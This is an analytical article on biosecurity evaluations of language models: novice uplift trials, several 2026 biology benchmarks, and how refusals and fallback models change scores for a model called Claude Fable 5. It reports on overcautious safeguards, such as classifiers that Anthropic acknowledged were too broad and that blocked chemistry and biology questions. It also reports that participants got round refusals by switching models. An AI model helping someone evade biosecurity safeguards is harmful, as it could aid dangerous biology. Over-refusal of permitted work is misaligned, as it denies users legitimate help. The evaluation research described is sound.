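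After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model that lets evidence from one task inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would complete a task with the internet alone, about 28% would complete it with a language model under this estimate, with an interval from about 15% to 52%. Under the statistical model, the probability that the effect is positive is 85.5%. Because the team chose this analysis after the fact, it deserves less weight than a planned one, but its upper limit still makes a very large effect from these language models unlikely.

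These results concern models from mid-2025. When the trial began, participants had o3, the Claude 4 models and Gemini 2.5, among others, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. The organisers chose the models partly for their VCT scores, so the trial pairs a benchmark result with a laboratory result. Models that outscored most virologists on the test gave novices a modest and uncertain advantage in the laboratory. The trial does not show whether 2026 models would do the same, and the team warns against treating its result as a worst case.

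Safety classifiers were off during the trial, so they cannot explain the small effect. Hong and colleagues suggest instead that benchmark questions suit models better than novices' questions do. Experts write VCT questions in precise technical language and include the facts that matter, whereas a novice may not know which facts matter or notice when the answer is wrong. More than two-thirds of VCT questions also include an image, but 40% of the people in the model group never uploaded a picture of their own work.

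Between the second and the eighth week, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to show than to describe. Heavier use of the models did not predict success in cell culture.

### Wrong advice in the transcripts

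A reanalysis by researchers at SecureBio and RAND found that the models often gave the novices wrong advice. The usual explanation for a gap between a written test and laboratory work is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice and find difficult to put into words. Under that explanation, the novices would have received correct advice but lacked the practical skill to follow it.

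Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the DNA assembly task in the model group. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose suitable pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a method of joining them. This is a computational problem, so a language model should be able to solve it if it has the sequences.

In the original data, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials asked for the correct pieces. Only 12 then produced the right DNA, which suggested that hands-on work was the main obstacle. But many participants had ordered several pieces, including wrong ones, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see which pieces each person used in the last attempt.

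| Model group, DNA assembly task | Original data | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the correct pieces of DNA | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | not counted | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |

In the last row of the original data, a plan counts as workable as long as the person ordered the correct pieces. By the new count, more than half of the 60 people began their last attempt with a plan that could not have worked, whatever their skill. In the transcripts, models frequently gave incorrect advice.

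The 41% probably overestimates how well novices in general handle the practical step. People who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench, and Rodriguez and colleagues note that those with a wrong plan might have failed later anyway. The reanalysis still weakens the claim that the trial revealed a barrier of manual skill, but it does not rule one out, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed.

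The organisers had chosen the models partly for their scores on LAB-Bench's Cloning Scenarios, where models can gain points by ruling out options. The mistakes that misled participants were also about cloning, and they happened in work done on a computer. A test that required a full plan, as CloningQA in LABBench2 does, would have been more likely to expose this weakness before anybody entered a laboratory. Part of the gap between the benchmark scores and the trial results therefore comes from benchmarks that were too easy, rather than from a limit on what any written test can predict.

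Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the models used in the trial with models from 2026. The newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had mattered most, and they handled poorly written prompts much better. The second improvement may be as important as the first, because novices write poor prompts and benchmarks almost never include them. The researchers conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but it rests on improvements in the models' text advice, and nobody in the comparison had to follow that advice in a laboratory.

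### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues compared novices with and without language models on tasks done entirely on a computer. They used models of about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial and found a much larger effect than the trial did.

The study used eight sets of tasks, including questions from the VCT, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Ten people, nearly all with backgrounds outside biology, such as English or film, answered the written questions. They alternated between working with models and working with only the internet, so each person's results could be compared across the two conditions. Another 47 people who could program did longer coding tasks, either with models or with only the internet. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a VCT question to 13 hours for the longest task.

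The odds of a right answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The paper reports this odds ratio as 4.16 times more accurate, but accuracy rose by a smaller factor. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%. In the paper's own rounding, accuracy rose from roughly 5% to a little over 17%, which is still a large increase of about three and a half times.

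On the VCT questions, novices with models scored 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2% in this study. Novices without models scored 5.1%, which is close to blind guessing, so an hour and a half of web searching taught them very little, as the test's designers had intended. Novices with models also scored higher than experts on the pathogen test (41.3% to 31.0%), but lower than them on routine molecular biology (25.3% to 32.5%).

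Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology questions, the models scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as the novices who could consult them. Zhang and colleagues found that deferring to the models was associated with higher scores.

"Uplift" has a limited meaning when the final product is a list of ticked statements. A novice can succeed by passing on the model's answer, so the study largely measures the models' benchmark scores again, minus whatever is lost when novices relay the answers. In the laboratory trial, participants had to use the answer to produce living cells and intact DNA. The two studies are compatible, and the difference between their results roughly indicates how much more a working experiment requires than a good written answer.

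Two results do not fit the general pattern. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 27.8%, more than the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on this exam. But the sample had only 18 questions, so 27.8% is about five correct answers, and a few participants had found questions from the exam posted online. On a long virology design task, novices without models scored slightly higher than those with models (58.2% versus 53.4%). The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to add.

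### How often safeguards got in the way

The models in the computer study kept whatever safeguards they normally had, and participants could switch to another model if one refused. According to the paper's summary, 89.6% of those with model access had little difficulty obtaining dual-use information. The more exact wording in the main text is that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards.

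The two statements are not equivalent. The figure comes from language models' labels of notes that participants wrote after each task. Participants were invited to describe cases in which a model had been unhelpful or frustrating, but were not asked about refusals. A participant who met a refusal, tried another model and forgot about it would count as having had no difficulty.

The labels are also unreliable. The label for a refusal by a model appears for 24.7% of participants in the model condition and 22.1% in the condition without models, so it must also have been applied to things other than refusals.

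The accuracy figures are better evidence. Any refusals that occurred did not prevent a large improvement on questions about human pathogens. When the team tested models alone, two refused most or all of the prompts in the long virology task and received zeros, which lowered the average score. For a person with access to several models, the most permissive one may matter more than the average. Estimating how often safeguards interfere would require the chat logs and a count of blocked requests.

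### Tacit knowledge and access to a laboratory

Writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed the biological safety evaluations of eight AI companies and concluded that these did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They identified two main gaps in the evaluations and another problem that makes both gaps harder to assess.

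The first gap is somatic tacit knowledge, the kind that depends on trained hands and eyes. The VCT covers know-how that colleagues usually pass on in conversation, and SecureBio showed that much of it can be put into written questions. But the test includes only what a virologist could put into words, and a multiple-choice question cannot measure whether someone can keep a culture free of contamination.

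Ho and Berg think that sceptics may exaggerate this point. They argue that virologists who discuss the risks do not rank manual skill above other obstacles, and that high scores on tests of other kinds of tacit knowledge should still shift sceptics' views somewhat. The laboratory trial, which ran just after they wrote, partly supports both sides. Most novices never completed the central tasks, but more than half of the group that had only the internet managed cell culture, which the organisers had expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor.

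The second gap is infrastructure. A well-equipped virology laboratory is expensive and difficult to assemble unnoticed, and troubleshooting questions do not test whether someone can get access to one. Ho and Berg report the counterargument that many people already have access, and that some routes to a weapon may not need such a laboratory. The trial does not settle this, because Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials. The work was also divided into separate tasks, so no participant had to use the result of one task in another.

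The third problem is that developers describe many of their own evaluations too briefly for outsiders to tell what a result means. Ho and Berg accept that some details could help an attacker, but point out that companies also omit harmless ones, such as the range of possible scores. Public tests like the VCT are easier to interpret, which is part of their value even where they are less realistic.

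Another objection to the VCT is that a novice would never get far enough to face the problems it covers. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a beginner that far. The trial partly supports this reply, since people with models got further through the steps. It also showed that beginners may get stuck without knowing it, as some did when they went to the bench with the wrong pieces of DNA.

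Ho and Berg thought the existing tests made the risk plausible without demonstrating it, but they did not conclude that it was small. They therefore considered Anthropic largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. They called for trials in real laboratories but expected these to leave doubts as well. A trial can overstate the help that a model gives if the tasks are too simple or if participants are supplied with things an attacker would lack. It can also understate the help if it is short and its participants are less determined than a serious attacker, and eight weeks of four-hour sessions is short by such an attacker's standards.

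## LifeSciBench, GeneBench-Pro and ABC-Bench as tests of longer research work

Many participants in the novice trial chose the wrong pieces of DNA before starting the lab work, and careful lab work could not correct that mistake. In much research, a scientist similarly selects data, cleans it, picks a method and draws a conclusion, and a mistake at any step affects the rest. Exam questions test such choices one at a time, but several benchmarks published in 2026 test them in sequence. Partial success, errors and refusals affect the score in different ways in these benchmarks.

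### Who wrote and reviewed LifeSciBench

OpenAI released LifeSciBench, a set of 750 open-response tasks, in June 2026. Liu, Ho and colleagues report in *LifeSciBench* that the 173 scientists who wrote the tasks all had doctorates and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. The tasks cover work such as designing experiments, analysing data and judging whether a laboratory finding is likely to matter for patients. About half require the model to use attached files or other source material, such as microscope images or raw sequencing data, and 79% involve more than one reasoning or decision step. The model can browse the web but gives only one reply.

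Experts reviewed every task in at least two rounds and required either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among specialists. A separate group of 453 experts then rated the tasks, and 98.3% agreed that they were realistic. The share who strongly agreed is 86.8% in the paper and 90.4% in OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026). This is good evidence that the tasks resemble industrial research, but the paper reports no human baseline, so we don't know what a competent scientist would score.

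### How a rubric becomes a score and a pass

LifeSciBench rubrics have about 25 criteria on average, each worth a set number of points. The normalised score is the points awarded divided by the points available. A response passes if its score is at least 70%.

Suppose a model scores 90%, 55% and 30% on three tasks, and only the first score is high enough to pass. Its mean score is 58%, but it passes only one task in three. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, had almost the same mean score and pass rate across the whole benchmark.

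| Model | Mean normalised score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 0.576 | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.519 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.515 | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.479 | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.399 | 13.0% |

A model's mean score and its pass rate can differ widely. A model that scored 57.6% on every task would pass none of them, while one that scored exactly 70% on 82% of the tasks and zero on the rest would pass 82% with nearly the same mean. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind earned at least half the points on average but passed less than a fifth of the time. Whether that partial work is useful depends on the task. A literature summary that misses one caveat may still save a scientist an afternoon of work, but a DNA construct with one wrong junction won't assemble.

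On 171 of the tasks (22.8%), every attempt by every model failed. These tasks may be beyond current models, or some of their rubrics may require points that few experts would think to include. A human baseline would help distinguish between these explanations.

### What the rubric and the grading model add

In one published task, the model must judge whether experiments in mice carrying human immune cells are enough to support a proposed antibody treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Only five of the rubric's 72 points are for concluding that the experiments are not enough, and the other 67 are for naming particular limitations of them. A response that listed every limitation but reached the wrong conclusion would therefore score 93% and pass.

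This weighting makes some sense, because a verdict alone is of little use to a drug developer. It also favours long answers, since a model that mentions every possible limitation will match more of the list. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, which presents a benchmark with fixed answers, names verbosity as a problem with standard rubric grading.

A rubric can also favour one method over another. In a task on the chemical marks that cells attach to DNA, 10 of the 68 points are for recommending one named method for filtering out unreliable measurements. A scientist who proposed a different sound method would not get those points.

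The grading model also makes errors. Liu, Ho and colleagues had experts regrade a sample of responses and compared their marks with the automatic ones, but the paper does not report how often the two disagreed. As a rough illustration, suppose a task has 25 criteria of equal weight and the grader misjudges each one independently 5% of the time. A response that truly meets 18 criteria should pass with 72%, but it would fail about 48% of the time. One that meets 17 should fail, but it would pass about 16% of the time. Over the whole benchmark, such errors would lower a mean score of 0.576 by less than one percentage point, because most of them cancel out. Random grading errors therefore affect the pass rate on borderline tasks much more than the mean. Consistent leniency towards one style of writing would not cancel out in either measure.

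The paper discloses that OpenAI built both the benchmark and the highest-scoring model. Three of the five tested models are OpenAI's, and none is from Anthropic. The models also received their files through different interfaces, which could explain some of the score differences between companies.

GPT-Rosalind's gains over GPT-5.5 were largest on criteria for explaining mechanisms, designing experiments and criticising evidence, at about 0.08 each, and the gain was 0.001 on criteria for producing an exact construct. This pattern could reflect better scientific judgement or a learned tendency to write fuller answers, since extra detail earns no credit when a task requires an exact sequence. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks, compared with 28.1% of those with files or links.

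The paper does not state how it counted refusals. Under a rubric, a bare refusal would earn almost no points, so any refusals probably lowered both measures.

### How one early error spoils a GeneBench-Pro result

OpenAI also built GeneBench-Pro, which has 129 problems in genetics and related fields (Li and Ho, 2026). In each problem, an agent (a model that can run code and act over many steps) receives a set of messy data files and must work out one or more numbers. A program checks the answers without a rubric, and the agent passes only if every number falls within a set tolerance.

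The data are simulated, so the designers can work out the right answer and check that plausible wrong analyses give clearly different answers. With real data, two competent analysts might make different but equally defensible choices, and the benchmark would mark one of them wrong. But simulated files lack some of the gaps and oddities of real studies.

In one problem, an invented screening programme tests adults for faults in a gene called DRX1. A child can develop the disease only if both parents are carriers. The agent must estimate the risk for a couple in which one partner, of African ancestry, has tested negative and the other comes from a supplied list:

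couple's risk = carrier risk after a negative test × carrier frequency among partners × 1/4

The correct carrier risk after a negative test is 0.0396, and the correct final answer is 0.00277. Together, these imply a carrier frequency of about 28% among partners. To get these figures, the agent first has to separate a real deletion in the gene from a harmless signal that resembles it, then find that the test often misses this deletion in people of African ancestry. Finally, it has to average over all the listed partners, because the tested ones are not a representative sample.

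An agent that assumed the test worked equally well for everyone might put the remaining carrier risk at 0.02. Even if it did everything else correctly, its final answer would be about 0.0014, half the true value. It would receive no credit, the same as an agent that never opened the files. Li and Ho defend this rule by arguing that a wrong final number can lead to a wrong decision even when the earlier work was good. They acknowledge that the resulting scores don't show how far each agent got.

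The problems contain between 3 and 13 decisions where a plausible wrong choice changes the answer, with a median of six. The chance of success falls with each additional decision, as it does in the all-or-nothing questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. If the decisions are independent, an agent that gets each one right 90% of the time would pass 73% of problems with three decisions, 53% of those with six and 25% of those with 13.

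### GeneBench-Pro scores and the problems that never yield

The best results in June 2026 were still low. The last column below is a rough conversion of each pass rate that assumes every problem has six decisions.

| Model, at its best setting | Pass rate | Implied success per decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 31.5% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.7% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.0% | 74% |
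| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.9% | 60% |

On these assumptions, raising the success rate per decision from 70% to 81% more than doubles the overall pass rate. The amount of reasoning also affects the pass rate, which was only 3.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning turned off.

However, this calculation does not describe the failures well. GPT-5.6 Sol had about ten attempts at each problem and never solved 45.7% of them. If every problem had the same 28.7% chance of success, only about 3% would have gone unsolved. Differences in length explain part of this gap, but many problems probably contain a decision that the model gets wrong nearly every time. Li and Ho did not break the results down by number of decisions, so the results do not directly show that longer problems are harder.

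A comparison of selected answers from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that when models fail, they have often noticed a problem in the data but carried on with the original method. One task was to estimate how a gene affects the amount of a protein, using measurements of six fragments of that protein. GPT-5.5 corrected for differences between laboratory plates and then averaged all six fragments. GPT-5.6 Sol saw that two fragments responded differently from the others and correctly left them out. These examples illustrate this kind of failure, but nobody counted how common it was.

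Some early answer keys were wrong. Eleven outside experts reviewed 84 candidate problems, and OpenAI withdrew two because of serious faults. In another, the reviewer found that a faulty formula had made a simulated correlation too low. OpenAI corrected the problems it kept, but 47 of the benchmark's 129 problems had no outside review. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 34.1% of the unreviewed problems and 25.7% of the reviewed ones. Uncaught errors would tend to lower the pass rate on the unreviewed problems, so the result doesn't suggest that there were many, although the two groups may differ in difficulty.

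The choice of problems also affects comparisons. OpenAI gave 50 of them to the testing company Artificial Analysis, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 16.3% of these. Another model that scored 20% on those 50 would have beaten GPT-5.6 Sol, even though 20% looks worse than 28.7%.

Refusals can hardly have affected the results. Li and Ho excluded attempts that ended in a provider error or an unreadable reply, which would probably have included most refusals. Those attempts and other technical failures made up fewer than 1% of runs.

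### ABC-Bench and its human baseline

Tasks that involve constructing DNA trigger biosecurity filters much more often than tasks in human genetics do. SecureBio's *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models, equipped with software tools, on three DNA construction tasks. In Fragment Design, the agent divides a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory could order and join. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes a program that makes a laboratory robot mix the right volumes of DNA and reagents. The third task concerns the safety checks that DNA suppliers apply to orders. It is the most sensitive of the three, and the paper withholds its prompt. A program grades all three tasks and gives partial credit.

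The human baseline comes from biologists with a doctorate or similar industry experience and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task and could not use AI. With 9 to 13 people per task, their mean scores were 0.33 on Fragment Design, 0.22 on the supplier-check task and 0.20 on the robot task. Every model beat the median expert on every task it was scored on.

These human scores probably understate what biologists can do. Most would design DNA fragments with a dedicated web tool or by hand, but the benchmark required them to write a program, and some of their errors were programming errors. The instructions for people included more hints than the instructions for models. The comparison is therefore good evidence that models are better than biologists at turning laboratory methods into code, but weaker evidence that they understand the methods better.

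Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues also tested the robot task in a laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a real robot, a human assistant passed any error messages back to the model, and all three attempts produced the correct DNA. The model did better than in the simulated version, possibly because it did not always check its own work in the simulation. Three successes with a standard commercial kit are a small sample, but they show that the simulated task tests more than the ability to solve a coding puzzle.

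### Refusals on ABC-Bench

Refusal rates ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the task and the model. On the robot task, only GPT-5.4 refused, in 10% of cases. On the supplier-check task, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every time, and Claude Opus 4 refused about 90% of the time, although the prompt had been written to hide its purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the older Claude Sonnet 4 never refused on any task.

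The published scores leave out refused cases. The last column below gives the end-to-end score on Fragment Design, where the results were mixed.

| Model | Share refused | Score when it answered | End-to-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
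| Kimi K2.5 | 1% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 52% | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Human experts | – | 0.33 | – |

Claude Opus 4.6 falls from first place to sixth when refusals count as failures, and Claude Opus 4 drops to roughly the level of the human experts. The last column is closer to what a laboratory that needs DNA fragments designed would experience. The score on answered cases is a more believable measure of competence here than on a virology exam. The cases in this task are variations on one problem, such as a different DNA sequence, so the refused ones were probably about as hard as the rest.

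Refusals included cases in which an agent submitted a partial answer and cited safety concerns. A language model identified these cases from the transcripts. The published score excludes these partial answers, though they might have earned some credit.

### ABLE and the arithmetic of a workflow

ABLE, another SecureBio benchmark, tests a longer project in which an agent has to redesign a viral protein with specialised biological AI models. These include ProteinMPNN, which proposes protein sequences, and AlphaFold3, which predicts their shapes. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) split the project into one planning task and eight practical tasks. Each task supplies the correct results of earlier steps where the agent needs them, so an early mistake does not lower later scores.

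Seven of the 15 models refused every task: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three versions of Claude Opus. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the two strongest models, while Claude Opus 4, released alongside it, refused everything. Their results differ because of their safeguards, so they can't be used to judge which of the two is better at protein design.

To estimate success on the whole project, Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying the success rates on the eight practical tasks. Gemini 3 Pro had a perfect score in every run on four of them, and its rates on the others were 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6:

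0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027

Gemini's average success rate over the eight tasks was 71%, but its estimated chance of completing the whole project was only 2.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 69%, and its estimated chance was zero because it never got a perfect score on identifying the parts of the protein that must not change. Each task was run only ten times, and a model that gets a perfect score 20% of the time would get none in ten runs about one time in ten, so the difference between 2.7% and zero is weak evidence that Gemini was better.

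The multiplication is also valid only if the steps succeed or fail independently. A real agent would carry its mistakes into later steps, which would lower its chances, but it could also go back and correct them.

Two of the open-weight models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, often stopped before using any tools. Excluding those runs raises DeepSeek's score for generating sequences from 0.29 to 0.97. These early stops are another kind of non-answer, unrelated to safety concerns, and they don't clearly show a lack of knowledge.

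Eleven human specialists did three of the tasks. They matched the best models at generating sequences, with a mean score of 0.86. On the written plan they scored 0.55, compared with 0.88 for the two strongest models. The planning score measures completeness against a rubric, and the specialists, who had one hour to write, may have left out steps they considered obvious.

### How one refusal erases earlier work

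A refusal at any step ends the run, so an agent that completes seven of eight steps correctly and refuses the last scores zero on the finished product. Scoring each step separately would give it 88%.

Each opportunity to refuse further lowers a model's chance of completing a long task. Suppose a model refuses 5% of steps and gets 90% of the others right, independently each time. Its chance of success on one step is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, and its chance of succeeding on all *k* steps is 0.855 to the power *k*.

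| Number of steps | Success without refusals | Success with 5% refused per step | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 86% | 5% |
| 4 | 66% | 53% | 19% |
| 8 | 43% | 29% | 34% |
| 13 | 25% | 13% | 49% |

A refusal rate that barely lowers scores on single questions therefore removes a third of the successes on eight-step projects. An agent's work also contains more text that could trigger a filter than a single question does, because each file the agent opens and each result it produces is added to the conversation.

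The loss is smaller if refusals cluster. A model that rejects 5% of projects at the first prompt and never refuses again loses only 5% of its successes, however long the projects are. Real refusals seem to cluster at least partly. Seven models refused all of ABLE, and Wintermute and colleagues (2026) report that refusals in BioSecBench-Refusal came mostly from provider filters that acted before the agent began to reason. But on Fragment Design, several models refused some runs and completed others, so a user could not have predicted which runs would finish.

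A single overall score doesn't show whether a model failed at step two or refused at step seven. Testers could tell these cases apart by recording where and why each run ended. ABLE also supplies intermediate answers, so a tester can still mark step five after a model refuses step four. This doesn't help when refusals are very common. SecureBio found that a pre-release model performed about as well as leading models on the ABLE tasks it answered, but the model refused so many tasks that SecureBio could do only limited further analysis.

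## Claude Fable 5 and the scores that changed with its refusals

In June 2026, the testing company Vals AI gave Claude Fable 5 two scores on GPQA Diamond, 93.18% and 55.56%. Fable 5's safeguards had blocked some of the questions. The first score includes another model's answers to those questions, given by Claude Opus 4.8, and the second counts them as wrong. Among the models Vals AI had tested, Fable 5 ranked 2nd by the first score and 94th by the second.

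Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and only selected organisations could use it. A very low biology score for Fable 5 is therefore more likely to result from refusals than from a lack of knowledge.

### What happened to a biology question in June

Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow range of questions related to biological weapons. For Fable 5, the company extended them to most requests about biology and chemistry.

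Anthropic said it used the safeguards because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and because the new models could do more real scientific work. In one test, models of this class were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The virus was a carrier for gene therapy, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were too broad and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner.

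When a request was blocked in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Through the API, the default was a refusal. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, shows that this refusal has the status code of a successful request, a stop code for refusal, a category such as "bio", and usually no text. A developer could also name a fallback model in the request, and the API would then return that model's answer.

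Because a refusal returns a success code, a test harness that checks only for errors will miss it. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for the institute's Inspect testing software, warns that by default a refused item is still scored and typically gets zero, which looks the same as a real failure. Testers can have Inspect report an error instead. If they name a fallback model, Inspect records which model produced each response.

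Some responses contained text from both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, states that flagged prompts never reached Fable 5, but Anthropic's documentation also describes blocks that occur partway through an answer. If the API was sending the answer piece by piece, Opus 4.8 continued from the text Fable 5 had already written; otherwise, Opus 4.8 started the answer over.

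After one fallback, the API could also send later requests in the same conversation straight to Opus 4.8 for about an hour. An agent working through 30 steps might therefore be switched to the weaker model at step four and finish the task on it, even if only step four contained anything sensitive.

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of customer sessions on average. Most of those sessions did not involve graduate-level chemistry, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the safeguards would trigger on a science benchmark.

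### How independent testers scored the blocked items

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release and published blended scores, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, and ranked first. The fallback answered in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions from GPQA, AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam. On GDPval-AA, a test of office work, the fallback answered in only 2% of tasks.

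Blending made a modest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Fable 5 scored 53% with fallbacks to Opus 4.8 on 9% of the questions, and Opus 4.8 alone scored a little under 46%. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on the blocked questions as on the rest, it contributed about 4 of the 53 points. Without those points, Fable 5's end-to-end score would have been about 49%, and its lead over Opus 4.8 would have been 3 points instead of 7.

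Vals AI also ran its tests with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) attributes this choice to a high rate of refusals through the API, especially on questions related to biology and cybersecurity. Unlike Artificial Analysis, Vals AI also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure. Readers can use these to work out how much of the score with the fallback came from Fable 5.

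Agents' Last Exam took a third approach, using logs to separate the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone from those that Opus 4.8 had worked on. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* describes the benchmark as a test of long professional tasks, graded by programs, in which an agent passes only if it completes the whole task. The organisers found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It often switched to Opus 4.8 in the middle of a task, and Claude Code, the Anthropic harness they used, recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer.

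Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8% and well above Opus 4.8's 15.8%. The pass rate was 17.6% on the diverted tasks and 22.0% combined. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since weighting the rates for the tasks Fable 5 handled alone and the diverted tasks by 65% and 35% gives 21.0%. The organisers may have used somewhat different sets of tasks for each figure.

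The fallback may not explain the gap of about five points in pass rate, because the diverted tasks differed from the rest and were mostly scientific, and Fable 5 might also have had a lower pass rate on them. To measure the fallback's effect, the organisers would have needed Fable 5's results on the same tasks with the classifiers off.

Some testers did not run Fable 5 on their private questions. Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to expose its private test set on those terms.

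### Working backwards from the two GPQA scores

Vals AI's two GPQA scores are enough to estimate how many questions the classifiers blocked. In the notation of the first section, with *a* and *p* for Fable 5's answer rate and accuracy and *q* for the accuracy of Opus 4.8 as the fallback:

blended score = *a* · *p* + (1 − *a*) · *q* = 93.18%

end-to-end score = *a* · *p* = 55.56%

Subtracting the second from the first leaves the fallback's contribution:

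(1 − *a*) · *q* = 37.62%

This assumes that both scores come from the same answers, so that Vals AI only changed how it marked the blocked questions.

Even if Opus 4.8 got every blocked question right, the classifiers must have blocked at least 37.62% of the test, or about 75 of its 198 questions. Fable 5 got 55.56% of the questions, or 110, right by itself, so the classifiers can have blocked at most the other 88. The exact number depends on how many of the blocked questions Opus 4.8 got right.

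| Opus 4.8's accuracy on blocked questions | Share blocked | Questions blocked | Fable 5's accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37.6% | about 75 | 89.1% |
| 95% | 39.6% | about 78 | 92.0% |
| 92.4% | 40.7% | about 81 | 93.7% |
| 90% | 41.8% | about 83 | 95.5% |
| 84.7% | 44.4% | 88 | 100% |

The middle row is the best single estimate. Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that the model scored 92.42% on the whole of GPQA Diamond, and the row applies the same score to the blocked questions. Its actual score on those questions may differ, because they came from particular subjects. But the table shows that the share blocked stays between 38% and 44% whatever Opus 4.8 scored on them.

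GPQA Diamond has only 19 biology questions, so even if the classifiers blocked all of them, at least 55 of the blocked questions were in chemistry or physics. Most of these were probably chemistry questions, since Anthropic's classifiers covered biology and chemistry together. The fall to 55.56% therefore came mainly from blocked chemistry questions, although it appeared in reports about a model that refused biology.

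Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology questions. A biology score from the blended run would therefore be based almost entirely on Opus 4.8's answers, and the end-to-end score would be close to zero. Neither score would measure how much biology Fable 5 knows, and its accuracy on the questions it answered would be based on a handful of them at most.

Two checks support the estimate for the test as a whole. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists a GPQA Diamond score of 94% among the results Anthropic published at launch. This is very close to the estimated 93.7% on the questions Fable 5 answered, so the underlying model probably did about as well on the blocked questions as on the others. The table also shows that Opus 4.8 got at least 84.7% of the blocked questions right. The classifiers were evidently reacting to the subject of a question, since they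 withheld Fable 5's answers to questions that the weaker Opus 4.8 usually got right.

### What the blended score credits to Fable 5

About 40% of the correct answers in the blended score of 93.18% came from Opus 4.8 (37.62 divided by 93.18). This score hardly depends on whether Fable 5 answers any of the test's 198 questions. If the classifiers had blocked all of them, the score would have been Opus 4.8's own 92.42%, less than one point lower.

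The lead of 0.76 points over Opus 4.8 is equivalent to one and a half questions. Vals AI reports a standard error of about 1.9 points for each model, so the lead is well within the noise. GPQA Diamond probably could not have distinguished the two models even without refusals.

On the Vals Index, which combines several tests of economically useful work, the same rule change lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Opus 4.8 scored about 70% on that index. If it did as well on the blocked tasks, the 0.22-point drop means the classifiers blocked about 0.3% of the work. If it succeeded on only 20% of the blocked tasks, the blocked share would still be just over 1%.

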